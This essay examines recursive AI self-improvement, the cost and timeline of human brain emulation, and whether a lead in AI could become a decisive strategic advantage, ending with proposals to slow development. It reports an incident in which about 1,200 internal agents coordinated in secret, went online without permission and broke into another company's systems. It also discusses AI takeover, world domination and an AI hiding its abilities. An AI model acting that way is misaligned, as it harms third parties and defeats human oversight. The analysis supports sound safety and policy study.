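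The interviews took place before almost all of the measurements above, and some experts have changed their minds since. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating METR's result gives superintelligence within a year. Both extrapolations assume that the trend continues, which is the point in dispute.

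Anthropic takes the possibility of a stall seriously but thinks it unlikely. In its essay, the company argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. This is a good reason to think AI can speed up research without making breakthroughs of its own. It is a weaker reason to expect the acceleration to last, because a faster search through small improvements will also use them up sooner.

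### What the measurements imply about the loop

AI's contribution to research has to keep growing for progress to stay fast, so a single speed-up does not lead to runaway self-improvement. Suppose AI speeds up research labour tenfold and then gets no more helpful. If labour and compute matter equally, research effort rises by a factor of about 3.2. If the returns to research are about 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, algorithms eventually become 3.2 times as good as they would otherwise have been, which is about one extra year of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. Progress then falls back to its old pace because the easier ideas have already been found.

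METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with this evidence. A year at double speed would improve algorithms 36-fold instead of threefold, putting them 12 times ahead. If the returns to research were 1, AI would have to speed up labour well over a hundredfold to achieve that, and nobody reports anything close. Either the returns are well above 1, in which case self-improvement could keep accelerating, or the test scores overstate how much algorithms have improved. The scores might do so if developers had moved compute into training that raises scores on tasks with clear answers. The lower estimate of 1.4 avoids this problem because it puts algorithms only 2.7 times ahead. That is a reason to take it seriously, though METR's team has seen evidence that outsiders cannot weigh.

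Lorica reports that the team also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a severe shortage of compute for experiments were going to stop the loop at this level of automation, it should have shown up by now. It could still appear later, when labour is so plentiful that almost all the delay comes from waiting for computers. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so readers cannot see how close any bottleneck might be.

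There is much less evidence about generation time. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks for its 80 rounds, or roughly four hours each, but it could change only the software around its model. Rounds that produce a new model take months, and faster coding shortens only part of each. If a six-month round consisted of two months of coding, one month of deciding what to do and three months of training, coding eight times as fast would cut it to four and a quarter months, and instant coding would cut it to four. Real projects overlap these stages, and AI might also shorten training by making its code more efficient. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 made a small training program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But that program began with plenty of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against expecting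 similar gains in real training runs.

Progress could double in pace because rounds of improvement take half as long or because each round achieves twice as much. Only shorter rounds would bring the loop closer to the conditions for a singularity. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's public report gives no figures for the separate stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell which has happened at Anthropic.

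## How far has brain emulation got, and what would one cost to run?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, a mouse brain or even the 300 neurons of a tiny worm. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a few small animals and built models that reproduce some of their behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it behaves as the brain does for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer would remember the event or find that it had forgotten.

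Building a brain emulation involves two largely separate tasks. The first is mapping how the neurons connect, which takes a scan. The second is working out the rules by which each neuron responds to signals and changes over time, which a scan doesn't directly show.

### Slicing the brain

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). To trace them and find the synapses, researchers need an image with a point every 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction. No method can image a whole living brain in that much detail, so the person or animal has to die first. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often about 30 nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice.

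The fastest of these microscopes use 91 beams at once and record up to about 200 million points a second in continuous use. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ points at 10-nanometre spacing, so twenty machines would take four years to scan it. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take roughly 190,000 machine-years. Each machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and several years' maintenance costs about as much again, so a human scan would cost roughly $100 billion. The raw images would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

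Tracing the neurons has been even harder than photographing them. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single tracing mistake can cut it in two or join it to a neighbour, so people have to find and correct the mistakes. In the largest human sample so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 150 million people a year. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the human work about 80-fold. It would still take nearly two million people a year, but the work is purely digital, and better AI could plausibly finish automating it.

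Cost estimates have already fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would need $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human corrections. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years might be enough.

### Swelling the brain

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details much less than 200 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes it swell evenly in every direction. The LICONN method swells mouse brain tissue about 16-fold. The microscope can then distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth, which is enough to trace the neurons.

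Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to swollen tissue to show which proteins are at each synapse. Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry, and two synapses that look alike can behave differently if they have different receptors.

With the standard microscope its developers used, LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years. A faster light microscope called ExA-SPIM records points 56 times as quickly and costs about $175,000 to $250,000. If LICONN's samples worked with optics that fast, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 machine-years, and $3–4 billion would buy enough microscopes to finish in a year. Nobody has combined the two at the necessary resolution, and ExA-SPIM has so far resolved only details of about 250 nanometres, which is much too coarse.

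The microscopes are only part of the expense, because technicians would also have to cut, swell and stain more than a million blocks of tissue. Schons extrapolates from mouse costs and estimates about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain and tens of billions for later ones.

The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins. This combination acts as a barcode, letting software match two pieces of a neuron even when the tissue between them is damaged. In a small sample of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these barcodes as with a single-colour label. Delivering the genes to almost every neuron in a large brain, as an emulation would require, is still an unsolved problem.

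### Finding the rules

Equations that researchers have tested for decades describe how neurons behave over a few thousandths of a second. Plasticity, the changes in connections by which a brain learns and remembers, is much less well understood. Some of these changes fade within a second, others take minutes or hours, and neurons grow and lose connections over days and weeks.

Most large brain models leave out the slower changes, so the strength of each connection stays fixed. A signal from a simulated eye still spreads through the network and reaches the muscles much as it would in the animal, because the wiring already contains whatever the animal had learned. But what happens today won't change the signal's effect tomorrow. An emulated person of this kind might follow a sentence, since activity circulating among neurons can hold information briefly, but would form no lasting memory of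 the conversation. Shulman's plan to teach thousands of copies in different ways would fail because the copies couldn't retain what they were taught.

A language model's weights are also fixed while people use it, but its developers know the training algorithm and can run it again. Researchers would have to watch the same synapses for hours or days to work out the brain's equivalent of that algorithm, but the methods with enough resolution to show the relevant details destroy the tissue.

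Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and then preserve and examine them at different times. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100, so a million would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature.

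Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep all affect mood or memory by changing the brain's chemistry. Slightly wrong rules could have a similar but lasting effect, so an emulation might start out as the original person and gradually become less like them.

Recordings from living brains help set a model's parameters, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. Different models can also fit the same recording, so researchers rule some out by stimulating chosen neurons with light and watching which others respond. One team did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from how the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch, through routes that even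 a perfect connectome would not show.

### Where each animal stands

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from several individuals | 136 neurons in a simulated body that crawls |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Particular circuits, and a simulated fish that holds its position in a current |
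| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Nearly the whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly corrected | About 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons corrected in the first release | Whole brain, with mostly guessed wiring |

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated its brain. The best model, BAAIWorm (2024), reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl but cannot learn, and its builders had to adjust the synapses until the model's neural activity resembled recordings from real worms. Schons argues that the worm is harder to emulate than its size suggests, because it squirms too much for software to keep track of its neurons. That explains some of the delay, but a wiring diagram may still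 leave out much of what a brain needs to work.

The evidence from fruit flies is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons. They gave every synapse the same basic strength and adjusted that one number until simulated sugar made a feeding neuron fire at about the right rate. They then used the model to make 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, and 91% agreed with experiments on real flies. Evidently the wiring alone can reveal a good deal about some circuits. But these two circuits were already well studied, most of the model's neurons stayed silent, and the model could not learn.

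Other groups have built detailed simulated bodies for flies. One of these bodies walks, flies and steers through winding trenches, but the artificial neural network that controls it was trained to imitate real flies and does not copy the fly's wiring. A lifelike video of a simulated fly is therefore weak evidence of emulation unless we know what controls the body.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. It contains about 166,000 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, and this should make it easier to connect a brain model to a body.

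Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can see the activity of most of their neurons. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, then scanned the same fish's brain. With the activity and wiring of a single animal, researchers should be able to test how well one predicts the other. Schons expected the full wiring map in 2026, but in September Google Research still described its work on fish as ongoing.

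Mouse brains are much harder to record because they are larger and scatter light, which hides the deeper neurons. The best recordings cover about a million neurons in the outer layers, or just over 1% of the brain. To emulate a mouse brain, researchers would have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, chemistry and connections. AI models trained on recordings can already predict activity in the mouse's visual cortex quite well, but they are simulations rather than emulations under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because they don't reproduce the brain's wiring.

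The most ambitious model of the human brain is a test of computing power. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip used for most AI. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells. Schons notes that they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, while real neurons have five to ten times as many.

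### How many chips would one person need?

A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. Suppose we model each neuron in moderate detail, as five connected compartments, and include long-term plasticity. The number of chips then comes from a calculation in four steps:

1. The simplest program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. At about eight operations per update, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 67 trillion a second of the kind required, so the job would take some 200,000 chips even before plasticity is added.
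2. Most of those updates do nothing, because an average neuron fires only about once a second. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. This takes about 100 operations a second per synapse instead of 80,000.
3. Memory is now the bottleneck. The chips must store the strength, destination and recent history of every synapse, whether or not it is active. At about 20 bytes each, that comes to 3.4 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation needs about 40,000 of them.
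4. Many synapses are weak, and leaving them out might do little harm. Removing half brings the total down to about 20,000 chips, and removing three-quarters brings it down to 10,000.

*AI 2027* forecasts that the world's supply of AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The table shows how many emulations these chips could run and uses a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Synapses kept | H100s per emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on 40 million chips | On 1% of them |
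|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Half | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| A quarter | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 | 40 |

Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, but for much simpler neurons, so the match is partly a coincidence.

The central figure of 20,000 assumes that a person would survive the loss of half their synapses, which is untested. The most important assumption is how much detail an emulation needs. The figures could be far too low if it has to track individual molecules inside each synapse, or far too high if the brain's useful work is much simpler than its biology. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, which is roughly 15 H100s' worth of the same kind of calculation. But nobody knows how to turn a particular person into a program that efficient.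 Training a neural network to imitate the emulation might do it, though the result would no longer have the brain's design.

Newer chips help because they have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them could store as much as 20,000 H100s.

### Emulations would not run a thousand times faster

The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the chips have to exchange signals as they go. To run at normal human speed, they must complete each step in 100 microseconds. Calculating what the neurons do takes about 11 microseconds per step on 20,000 H100s. At five times human speed, the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the calculation.

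More chips would speed up the calculation, but signals would still take time to travel between them. At a thousand times human speed, each step of the simulation would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Real neurons also take time to affect each other, so software could exchange signals less often. Special-purpose chips might also be much faster. Even so, the first emulations would probably think at one to five times human speed.

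This weakens the best argument that emulations could keep up with engineered minds, which depended on operators being able to teach new copies and select the best within hours. At five times human speed, a year's course takes ten weeks, not much less than a three-month training run. Even with every AI chip in the world, operators could choose from only about 2,000 copies at a time.

### What else could the same chips do?

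An emulation would first compete with the person it was copied from. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour. An emulation running on 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per hour of thinking if it ran at five times human speed. Depending on its speed, its cost would have to fall 40-fold to 200-fold before it could undercut a living expert. If memory improved about 1.5-fold a year, as AI chips have, that alone would close the gap in 9 to 13 years, although better emulation software could shorten the wait.

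An emulation would cost far more to run than a language model. If one copy of a leading model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, each of which can usually serve several users at once. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. A 2,000-word memo from a leading model costs less than ten cents, while an emulation that spent four hours writing it at normal speed would cost $160,000.

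These comparisons assume the AI can do the job well enough. When it can't, a living expert would usually still be cheaper than an emulated one. An emulation might be worth the money if the expert had died, or if the work depended on one person's judgement and had to be done faster than that person could think. Hanson's economy of billions of emulated workers would need far cheaper emulations than these.

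### When could the first one arrive?

Schons thinks researchers could produce a good emulation of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. He suggests a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He considers these dates optimistic and says the human one could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

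In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, gave the same estimate of three to eight years for emulating a fish or fly brain, and "a few decades" for a human one. Its estimate is not independent of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, because one of its researchers helped write the report and its article relies on that work.

More funding could bring brain emulation sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. A programme with even a small fraction of the AI industry's budget could try many more methods at once, but hardly anyone expects such a programme before AI can do most research itself.

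If AI far better than any human scientist arrived tomorrow and made emulation a priority, it could automate the tracing, design better experiments and write better simulation software. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak through tissue, and the main stages would have to happen largely in order. Researchers would need some of the plasticity rules before they could tell whether an emulated mouse worked properly. They would want a working mouse emulation before scanning a human brain, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back for an important molecule they had missed. The whole sequence might take six months if everything worked the first time and the project spent about $10 billion on equipment, but it is more likely to take over a year.

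Six months looks very optimistic given how many microscopes the project would need. Scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 of the fast light microscopes to finish in a year, or 64,000 to finish in three months. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The AI would have to expand that industry more than a hundredfold while still finding out what the microscopes should detect.

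Schons doubts that AI would speed up the work that much. The process has dozens of interdependent stages, any of which can fail, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. His objection applies most strongly to AI like today's. An AI that could run thousands of robotic laboratories might gain that practice quickly, but it could not make a neuron mature in a day.

Either way, human emulations would probably arrive well after engineered minds that can do most scientific research. Emulations could arrive first only if AI development halted for a long time or stalled for much longer than the recent record suggests. Otherwise, even on the fastest schedule, engineered minds would have at least six months to improve themselves before the first human emulation was running.

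## Would a lead in self-improvement become decisive?

A six-month head start for engineered minds might leave emulations nothing to compete for if the engineered minds were improving fast enough, but if they were improving slowly, they might have barely changed by the time emulations arrived.

Nick Bostrom calls the second situation a decisive strategic advantage. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, quotes the definition as having enough technological and other advantages to "achieve complete world domination". That is much more than being ahead, since a company can sell the best product for decades without being able to overrule any government.

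*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises how Bostrom thought one project might gain a decisive lead. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress in AI is accelerating, a runner-up that starts only slightly later may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader then has to use its superiority before anyone copies its methods or a government seizes them. If it succeeds, it can form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

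Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to take that last step. A reader discussing Grace's summary gave the example of the United States when it alone had atomic bombs. Its government would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI that was not afraid of risk might accept. An AI might also have less trouble with disloyal staff if it could do the work with copies of itself.

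Copies do not automatically take the same side, though. Grace points out that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because its copies might work for many different owners. An incident described by Chan and colleagues makes this a little less reassuring. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of security tests to complete separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents all had one owner, so the incident does not show that copies belonging to rivals would collude.

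### How much is three months worth?

Suppose two projects improve at the same steady rate and one is ahead by a fixed number of months. The size of the gap is:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Lead | If capability doubles yearly | If it doubles every three months | If it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
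| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

If growth is accelerating, the gap in capability widens even when the lead in time stays the same. In the earlier worked example, each doubling is faster than the last. If a second project follows the same path three months behind, the leader's AI is 1.7 times as capable as the follower's after its first doubling. When the leader's AI reaches 128 times its starting level, the follower's has reached about 11 times, so the leader's is about 12 times as capable.

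The gap could close again. In the last of Ord's growth phases, capability levels off, and a follower held back by the same limits would reach the same level three months after the leader. The lead would be temporary unless the leader used it before then.

An eightfold lead may also not be decisive. If capability means efficiency, the leader can run eight times as many AI workers on the same chips, and a rival with eight times the chips can match it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in a guest contribution to Grace's summary that a small group with better technology usually still does less research than everyone else combined, and usually ends up selling or leasing that technology. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which would take a lead of more than 13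 months at one doubling a month. A company with $100 billion to spend would need only a hundredfold gain, or a lead of just under seven months.

One reader replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the main armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought a company that became enormously rich was more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with large-scale theft. But he allowed that what is valuable could change suddenly. If AI research jumped from a small share of the economy's value to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

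People who think small groups can win often mention Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others answered that the conquests were largely due to disease and local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. I find that more persuasive than the original example, but the Spanish also had weapons and immunities from a continent that had developed separately for thousands of years. AI companies hire each other's staff, so they have nothing like that separation.

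Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that one project could win even if AI transformed the world gradually. He later wrote that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed". Any argument from lead times also has a weakness, because it assumes that a lead stays about as long in months while everything else speeds up. Faster AI might also speed up spying, reverse-engineering and rediscovery, which would shorten the lead. If a three-month lead shrank to three days, the leader's capability advantage would be only about 7%, even if capability doubled every month.

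### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would make growth much faster, but disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky expected one AI, perhaps in somebody's basement, to get ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together, because no single project could do all the work. Their reasons included several predictions people could later check.

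| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand | Almost no chance of working | Promising | Language models learned from text instead |
| Which comes first | Probably AI | Emulations slightly more likely | AI is far ahead |
| Moving knowledge between AIs | Very hard | Easier as designs converge | Designs converged, and some methods work |
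| Sharing better algorithms | Gains mostly stay with the AI that made them | Gains spread | Gains spread widely |
| Hardware | A 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Hardware matters a great deal | Progress has needed vastly more compute |
| Existing human knowledge | A good design could skip most of it | Essential | Mixed |

About 15 years after the debate, a reader scored the predictions in its roughly 700 pages and put Hanson slightly ahead, mainly for his predictions about sharing and hardware. Other readers disputed some of the scores. For example, developers still cannot simply merge separately trained networks, so Yudkowsky was partly right about moving knowledge between AIs. The result in the last row depends on whether AlphaGo Zero or language models are the better guide to later AI. Neither man made many predictions clear enough to settle such arguments.

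The results on sharing matter most for whether a lead becomes decisive, but they may not continue to hold. Developers could all adopt the transformer because Google published it. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If companies use their best models only for their own research, rivals can't rent them or learn from their answers, and growth becomes more local. The article also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and Anthropic disclosed it. A company seeking power over its rivals would have good reason to keep a more practical attack secret.

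For now, a handful of large companies are building the most advanced systems, which fits neither man's scenario. Almost no one working in a basement could afford the necessary compute, but development isn't spread across the whole economy either.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano took over the case for gradual change as Hanson's emulations came to look less likely. Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that an AI mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is very good at it, so the world would get some warning. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

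Yudkowsky replied that steady progress can have sudden effects. In his example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in only a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 changes everything. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and thought a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to act.

Christiano's mediocre stage has arrived, since AI now speeds up research that people still direct. His prediction about output is unresolved. Chan and colleagues note that AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. The world economy, however, still takes well over a decade to double. This fits Yudkowsky's point that economic statistics may give little warning.

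### What could keep human-derived minds in the contest?

If methods leak quickly, no single company may ever gain a decisive advantage. Leaks would help emulations much less than engineered minds, because anyone with enough chips can use a leaked training method to build an engineered mind, but an emulation cannot use it to retrain itself. Engineered minds as a group could therefore outpace emulations even if no engineered mind dominated the others.

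Emulations could use engineered AI as a tool, as living people do, but this works only while human judgement improves on what the AI would do alone. A reader of Grace's summary mentioned a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program rated about 3,050, lost 3.5–0.5 to a program rated 3,290. The programs' ratings alone predict a score of about 3.2–0.8, so there is no sign that Naroditsky helped. Four games are too few to rule out a small benefit, and most work depends less on calculation than chess does.

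Trade might also help those who fall behind. A leader often gains more by selling a technology than by hoarding it, and Grace suggests that a lone inventor of writing would have been unwise to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power alone. Economists also point out that a weaker producer can usually gain from trade, because the stronger one does better by concentrating on what it does best. But emulations and engineered minds would compete for the same chips. If an emulation's work earned $500 an hour and engineered minds on the same hardware earned $50,000, the hardware's owner would rent it to someone running engineered minds. The emulation could still sell its work, but only if it owned its hardware or found someone willing to subsidise it.

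Physical industry would slow the leader down. Chan and colleagues note that even AI far better than people at most things would have to wait for experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators. If robot factories could double only about once a year, as Forethought estimated, a three-month lead in building them would give the leader only about 1.2 times as many as its nearest rival.

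Some kinds of attack would not require building new factories. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. A group with secret access to the best AI might also use it to persuade important officials. Emulations would be especially vulnerable to hacking, because an intruder could copy, alter or delete the emulated person as well as their files.

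### Does it matter which kind comes first?

The world's offices, laws, markets and governments suit human minds. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson argued that they would stay that way longer if emulations arrived before other software had replaced most human workers. He compared human minds to an old software framework. When a new framework takes over, people redesign more from scratch. A Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wanted to influence the software of 2016 should therefore have hoped that Microsoft would stay dominant, because its later products were the most likely to build on that engineer's work.

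If ordinary software replaces human workers first, its designers will copy whatever they understand about the brain, which may not be much. By the time they understand more, they may have invested so heavily in other methods that switching is no longer worthwhile.

If emulations come first, they take over most jobs and cost less than people did. Designers then have a reason to keep using human-like minds, and to build systems for communication, trade, war and politics around them. Emulations would also try to take brain software apart and reuse the pieces, so later software would inherit more from the human mind. Hanson measured the duration of this influence in doublings of the economy, which might come very quickly in such a world, so an influence lasting many doublings could still last only a short time in years.

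A reader asked what lasting influence horses had on transport just by coming between walking and cars. The reply was that horses' needs were so close to ours that people changed little to accommodate them. That's a fair answer, but it also suggests that an intermediate stage can last thousands of years and leave few traces.

Human emulations are perhaps decades away, so on current timelines engineered minds look much more likely to come first, the order Hanson favoured less. Language models have softened the consequences somewhat, because they fit human institutions well enough that their owners have no immediate need to replace those institutions. But engineered minds that dealt mostly with each other would have less and less reason to keep human institutions.

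### Combining the two

A mind might be partly human-derived and partly engineered. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) discusses a proposal to connect AI to the human nervous system so that the AI works out how to achieve what the person wants. Eth expected this to be easier with an emulation, because engineers could connect the AI to simulated neurons without surgery.

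Speed is the main difficulty. Suppose the engineered part does 90% of the work a thousand times as fast as a person, and the emulated part does the other 10% at normal human speed. The combination is only about ten times as fast as a person, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for the emulated part. Cutting the emulated share to 1% makes it about 90 times as fast. Eth hoped emulations would think fast enough to avoid this problem, citing Hanson's estimate of about a thousand times human speed, but the first ones would probably run at one to five times human speed.

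Competition would therefore push combined minds to use their human part less. An emulation that set the goals once a day and checked the results would slow the combined mind only a little, but, much like a person supervising a language model, it would have to trust most of what the engineered part did in between.

### Would people trust a copied human more?

People might choose to rely on human-derived minds even if those minds were weaker. Eth argued for developing emulation first, although he expected engineered minds to become more powerful eventually. An emulation would start with whatever compassion and sense of fairness the original person had, while nobody knows how to specify such values for an engineered mind. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have some experience of spotting dangerous people, and none of the billions of human-level minds already in the world has taken it over.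 If an emulation did turn out to be dangerous, its tangled brain would slow its self-improvement, giving people more time to stop it.

Bostrom preferred that engineered minds arrive before emulations. If engineered minds will eventually be the most powerful kind, humanity has to survive their arrival whatever happens first, and starting with emulations adds another dangerous transition. Eth replied that the second transition would be safer if carefully chosen emulations managed it, because they could be cleverer and faster than living researchers. This is reasonable if people choose carefully and the emulations have time to work. But Eth conceded that in Hanson's competitive economy, employers would select emulations mainly for profit, and companies might skip safeguards in the race to build something better.

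A copied human need not stay benign, either. No one has ever been able to make a million copies of themselves, so neither psychiatric tests nor the fact that no one has taken over the world shows how a person with that ability would behave. Every change to an emulation's brain also risks changing its values. Eth expected emulations to avoid edits that would turn them into people they did not want to be, but an emulation whose values had already shifted might see no problem with the next edit. The more its operators altered it to keep up with engineered minds, the less they could rely on the original person's character.

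These arguments for trust do not apply to all human-derived minds. Eth agreed with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI could be the most dangerous kind, because it might be as hard to understand as a brain but lack a person's compassion. Much of the research needed for emulation would also help people build brain-inspired AI, so a project aiming for emulations, the most trusted kind of mind, could produce brain-inspired AI first.

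### Slowing the loop

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Within hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

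Amodei (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

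A wait of this kind reduces the value of a lead. If each loop takes one month and doubles capability, a three-month lead makes the leader 8 times as capable as its rival. Adding 90 days makes each loop last about four months, and the same lead then makes the leader only 1.7 times as capable. The rule would also set a minimum length for each loop. It would have less effect on loops that already take six months, since it would lengthen them by half at most.

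This calculation assumes that research stops during the wait, but developers could carry on with their previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In practice, companies would have an incentive to argue that a new model was not "significantly" more capable.

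Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the acceleration. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher, arguing that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down whether or not its competitors agree to.

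Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Even one mandatory 90-day wait could use up most or all of an American company's three-month lead over a foreign rival that ignores the rule. Lifland, by contrast, sees the short American lead as a reason for the United States to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international agreement, resuming only if that fails. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress.

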